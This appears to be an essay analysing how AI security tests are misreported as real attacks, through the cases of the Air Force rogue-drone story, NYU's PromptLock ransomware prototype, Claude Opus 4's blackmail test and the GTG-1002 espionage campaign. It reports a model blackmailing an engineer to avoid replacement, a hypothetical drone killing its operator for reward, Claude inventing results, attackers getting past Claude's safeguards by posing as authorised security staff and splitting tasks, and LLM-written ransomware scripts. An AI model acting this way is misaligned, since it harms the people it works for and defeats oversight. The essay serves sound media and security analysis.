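Exercises have the opposite reporting problem, because a successful attack makes a better publication than a failed one. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) gives a success rate of about 50% for an attack on ChatGPT Agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had found two flaws that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. CAISI at first thought the flaws could not be exploited, and the attack worked only after its experts combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent.

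The 50% is the success rate of the method CAISI ended up with, not of everything it tried. Suppose a team tries twenty methods, of which nineteen never work and one works half the time. The average success rate is 2.5%, but the published one will probably be 50%. That is the right number for a company deciding whether to fix the flaw, since an attacker needs only one good method. But it is far too high as a prediction of the share of attacks that will succeed next year, unless attackers discover the same method.

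Some testers do publish negative results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. AISI also reported Sol's failure to solve Zero Energy alongside the successes of the two Astra models. These examples don't show how many other negative results remain unpublished, so anyone who averages the published success rates is averaging an unknown selection of the tests.

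## Simulated results reported as real events

Many readers can mistake a sound test result for news of a real attack. Each retelling tends to be shorter than the last, and phrases like "in a simulation" or "proof of concept" are easy to cut. Sometimes the first account already contains the mistake, as when a US Air Force colonel described a drone that turned on its operator.

### The Air Force's rogue drone

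In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, and the society published a summary. According to the passage copied by Willison (2023), "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone" assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator having the final say on each strike. In this account, the drone earned points for destroying missiles, and it killed the operator because refused strikes kept it from earning them. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

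The story reached Twitter and, on 1 June, the press. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a tweet that was shared hundreds of times. The tweet's text didn't mention a simulation, although the attached screenshot did. *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023), on the website of the radio station 98.7 The River, called the drone's behaviour "this incident".

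The best-known article was Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. Vice had asked Air Force units for comment but published without a reply. The opening sentence, which Slashdot preserves, stated that a drone had "killed its human operator in a simulated test". Vice then changed the headline and text three times in less than eleven hours:

- On 1 June at 8:37 pm, it put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no actual human had died.
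- On 2 June at 12:55 am, it added the Air Force's denial that it had run any such simulation.
- On 2 June at 7:30 am, it added Hamilton's admission that he "misspoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

The new headline, which Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) reproduces, began "USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke'". Vice's first change dealt with a fairly minor problem, since the original headline already included the words "Simulated Test". The larger error came from Hamilton, who said "We were training it in simulation" in the Society's account, although no test had taken place. A journalist who quoted him accurately would still have misled readers.

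The official explanations don't quite agree. In Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), spokesperson Ann Stefanek thought people had probably taken Colonel Hamilton's remarks out of context. Hamilton said instead that he had misspoken, and more context would hardly have changed the meaning of "we trained the system". IEEE Spectrum later attributed the story partly to a misquote, which doesn't fit Hamilton's explanation either. Full Fact couldn't verify which simulations the Air Force had run, and concluded only that there was no evidence for the story as first told.

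Hamilton added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. This is reasonable, because if a system earns points only for destroying missiles, nothing in the scoring protects the operator. But the thought experiment can't show whether a trained system would actually learn to attack the operator. A simulation would have shown this, and Hamilton's listeners thought he was reporting the result of one when he was making a prediction.

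The correction came quickly and many outlets carried it, but it didn't reach every copy of the story. Channel 4 reports that Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, checked an Instagram video that made the claim on 2 June, the day of the retraction. Lead Stories addressed an Instagram post with a screenshot of Vice's old headline, which Vice could not update. The headline of Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* still described a drone attacking its operator in a copy from June 2026. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* judged that people had largely ignored the correction, but this is a commentator's impression, not a measurement.

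### PromptLock

The first announcement of PromptLock included the right label. PromptLock is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the Slovakian security company ESET, had never seen ransomware of this kind before. Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025) reports that he found it on the morning of 26 August 2025 and that ESET announced it later that day. The sample was on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

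PromptLock's main program contained fixed instructions for a language model instead of finished attack code. The model wrote small scripts that listed the files on a computer, inspected them, copied some out and encrypted them. If a script failed, the program sent the error log back to the model and asked for a corrected version. Because the model wrote new scripts each time, security software would have trouble recognising them.

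ESET (2025) wrote that PromptLock "was not spotted in actual attacks" and was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. One clue was that the Bitcoin address in its instructions reportedly belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, so an attacker using that address would not have received the ransom.

ESET's press release of 27 August kept the label "proof of concept" but called the discovery a "potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate" and said the threat "is very real". Others left the label out. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* carried the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models" and joked that the technology had convinced "at least some ransomware operators". A team at New York University (NYU) had written the program for a research project, and no ransomware operators were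 using it.

Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of the NYU team's paper, told CyberScoop for *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded PromptLock to VirusTotal during final testing. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains that the team hadn't clearly marked the files as academic. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET discovered the truth two days after the announcement, while ESET dates its public update 3 September, eight days after the announcement, so the correction took longer than Vice's by either account.

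*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a paper from NYU, tested whether a model could direct an attack from beginning to end "under controlled conditions". In the laboratory, the models correctly flagged 63% to 96% of sensitive files, depending on the type of machine, and one complete attack used about 70 cents' worth of a commercial AI service. The paper acknowledges that the prototype could not stay on a machine after discovery, spread to others or use advanced methods to avoid detection.

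The corrections introduced a new error. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* said that ESET had claimed to find the malware "in the wild", although ESET's post had said there were no known attacks. The phrase probably caused some of the confusion. CyberScoop also used it for code that ESET had found on VirusTotal. A file on a public website is "in the wild" only in the sense that it has left the laboratory, and it may never have been used in an attack.

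Raz overstated the case in arguing that the false alarm showed such systems are "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". ESET had correctly judged the program to be a probable proof of concept, and told CyberScoop so at the time. It had failed to identify who wrote the program, but that is hard to do from an unlabelled file.

PCMag, The Register and CyberScoop all covered NYU's role in early September, but some later accounts left it out. In the foreword to its December report on the second half of 2025, ESET wrote that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" with PromptLock's discovery, and didn't mention NYU. Two pages later, on the report's sixth page, ESET explained that PromptLock was a proof of concept and that the NYU team had confirmed this. The company's online summary and press release repeated the foreword's version.

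Short accounts of PromptLock could easily lead readers to conclude that criminals were using it. Digital Watch's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat* cites ESET's report as showing that AI-powered malware "is now targeting systems globally", and names PromptLock as an example of an "active threat". The headline of TechRadar's *AI-created ransomware and NFC attacks lead the surge in new cyberattacks* presents PromptLock as part of the surge, although it had not been used in any known attack.

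ESET could have supported the phrase "from theory to reality" in its foreword with two other pieces of malware from the same report. QuietVault steals passwords and access tokens, and PromptSteal collects documents. Both query AI models while they run, and researchers had observed both in real attacks.

### The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic described its blackmail test in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which explains how Anthropic tested the model before release. The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

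The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and reported that the model tended to use milder methods when it had them, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

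This was a simulation. The threats were genuine outputs of the model, but the engineer, the affair and the replacement did not exist.

TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article mentioned the fictional company, but the headline reads as if the model routinely does this to real engineers. People have gone slightly further in retelling the story, saying that Claude blackmailed one of Anthropic's own staff.

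Unlike Hamilton, Anthropic had nothing to retract, because the system card had labelled the scenario correctly from the start. The nearest thing to a correction came in June, when Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that put 16 models from several developers in similar situations, and stated in it that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. A correction of this kind is unlikely to reach as many readers as the error did. No outlet had to withdraw its article, so there was no second round of headlines like the one that followed Hamilton's admission.

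The 84% rate applies to one version of one scenario, so a company that uses Claude to answer customers' emails can't infer from it that the assistant will threaten anyone. Dismissing the result as role-play would also be careless, because a model that chooses blackmail when it has a motive, a secret and no better option has a problem worth fixing before anyone puts it in charge of a real mailbox.

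### Where the label disappears, and who benefits

Summaries are risky because the writer has to explain why a finding matters before explaining what it was. ESET's foreword explained why PromptLock mattered but left what it was to a later page. The stronger reading suits a company that sells protection against malware. It also suited ESET's reputation as a forecaster, since the report's chapter on PromptLock is titled "Prediction made; prediction fulfilled". The Royal Aeronautical Society's summary, by contrast, repeated Hamilton's own claim, and its writers could have caught the error only by asking him when and where the test took place.

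A publisher can gain readers by making a simulation sound real in a headline, without writing anything false. "Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test" includes the word "Simulated", but only after the killing. Such stories also give people who already fear AI a vivid example. Sandboxx suggests that the drone story seemed like vindication to those who had long worried about military AI. Critics who use these stories take a risk, because if one is debunked, people who think all warnings about AI are exaggerated can cite it as an example.

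Small changes in vendors' reports can add up to a misleading account for readers who never see the original research. In August, ESET wrote that PromptLock's function for destroying data appeared not to work yet. On a later page for business customers, ESET wrote that the malware "can encrypt, exfiltrate or destroy a victim's data". Tony Anscombe, the company's chief security evangelist, told IT-Online that "what we haven't seen until now" was AI "being used in or during an attack". He then introduced PromptLock, although nobody was known to have used it in an attack.

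Researchers benefit too. Raz told CyberScoop that leaving the file on VirusTotal had been "a stroke of luck", and that coverage became widespread because people presented the malware as being in the wild. His team had not planned this and had to announce the project early because of the attention, but it got far more publicity than most academic prototypes do.

A developer that publishes a frightening result about its own model can look honest and make its product look powerful, but it can also put off customers. Anthropic stated the limits of the blackmail result when it published it, so the company can't simply be blamed for reports that present the simulation as a real event. Its competitors could benefit from those reports, at least until somebody runs the same test on their models.

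The OECD monitor's entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) correctly labels PromptLock a hazard, but its automatic notes call two of the five grouped articles incidents. According to one note, the program "directly causes harm" by encrypting users' data. This confuses what the program was built to do with something it had done to a victim. Both articles appeared after ESET's update of 3 September. A researcher who downloaded the labels for individual articles would copy these errors.

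Later citations often list a test with real attacks and drop the label that identifies it as a test. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, Google's threat researchers listed PromptLock as a proof of concept beside malware they had seen in use. That list was accurate, but shortening it to "AI malware such as PromptLock" removes the only sign that PromptLock was a proof of concept. Guides that describe all ATLAS cases as "real-world" similarly omit the distinction between tests and attacks.

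These benefits don't show that anyone dropped a label deliberately. Much of the problem comes from haste, and from the people who know the details rarely writing the headlines. But the benefits help explain why the mistakes mostly turn tests into attacks rather than the reverse. A writer who accidentally made an attack sound like a test would have a duller story, and an editor would be more likely to question it.

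### GTG-1002 and the opposite error

Criminals have used AI for extortion, though readers who were misled by PromptLock may be too suspicious of such reports. In the same month that ESET found NYU's prototype, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data and extort money. According to CyberScoop, there were at least 17 targets, including health care, emergency services and religious organisations. SecurityWeek noted that the criminal activity included everything the NYU prototype was designed to do.

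The argument over GTG-1002 was harder to settle. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic said the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

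The attackers got Claude's help partly by presenting a real intrusion as authorised security work. According to ESET's December report, they posed as employees of a legitimate cybersecurity company and split the attack into many harmless-looking steps. The reverse happened with PromptLock, a research prototype that the press reported as real malware.

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. It named no victims and included no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or digital fingerprints of their files. Other defenders use these indicators to search their own logs for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the lack of indicators. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica he didn't believe that attackers could get such obedient work out of models that frustrated everyone else.

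Anthropic had partly addressed these doubts in its account. It said it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company should have been able to check parts of the story. It also admitted that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the Claude it described was less like the perfectly obedient machine that Tentler doubted. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a claim about speed from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Such a large change didn't reassure readers who were already wondering how carefully Anthropic had written the rest.

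Outsiders still lack the missing evidence. A developer may have good reasons to protect victims and continuing investigations, but those reasons don't obviously justify withholding every server address. ESET's summary of the campaign relies on Anthropic's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The doubts weaken some of Anthropic's claims more than others. The claim that somebody misused Claude to attack real organisations is fairly credible, because Anthropic could see the accounts and had little to gain from inventing a failure of its own safeguards. The attribution to China is harder to assess without technical traces. The 80% to 90% figure is the weakest claim, because it depends on how Anthropic divided and counted the work. ESET, summarising the campaign, emphasised that human expertise "remained essential" for preparing the attack framework, choosing targets and overseeing the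 operation. A sceptic can reject the percentage and still classify GTG-1002 as an incident.

Server addresses and a statement from one victim would do more to settle the matter than arguments about Anthropic's motives, which can be made either way. A critic could say that Anthropic benefits from making its model look formidable, or from encouraging regulation that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Anthropic could reply that the announcement also told the public that spies had got past its safeguards.

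### Does crying wolf cost anything?

The usual argument is that exaggerated reports make people ignore true ones. A hospital's security manager who spends a weekend preparing for PromptLock and then learns that it came from a university may be slower to react to the next warning. Full Fact argues more broadly that misleading claims can harm people and institutions and are hard to correct once they have spread.

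A false alarm may help. Raz thought it "pretty good" that people had started discussing PromptLock and defences against it, since nobody had shown this kind of technology before. The NYU team's advice, which included monitoring access to sensitive files and controlling connections to outside AI services, is useful whether or not a criminal wrote the program.

People have argued that exaggerated reports about the drone, PromptLock and the blackmail test harmed the credibility of security researchers, but this harm has not been measured. Counts of shares and articles show how far a claim spread, but not whether readers later trusted researchers less. Testing that would require giving one group an exaggerated report followed by its correction, giving another group an accurate report, and comparing how both respond to a later warning that is true. Until then, the better reason for accurate labels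 is the more immediate risk that a company that thinks PromptLock is already attacking businesses will spend money defending against it that it needed to defend against QuietVault.

Accuracy doesn't have to cost much space. CyberMaterial's *AI Systems Used for Ransomware Attacks* (2025) appeared on 28 August, before ESET's public update, so its writer may not have known about NYU. But ESET had already written that it knew of no attacks, and the headline could have reflected that. With what NYU has since explained, a headline can state the test, the target and the effect in thirteen words:

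*In NYU Lab Trial, AI-Driven Ransomware Steals or Encrypts Files on Test Computers*
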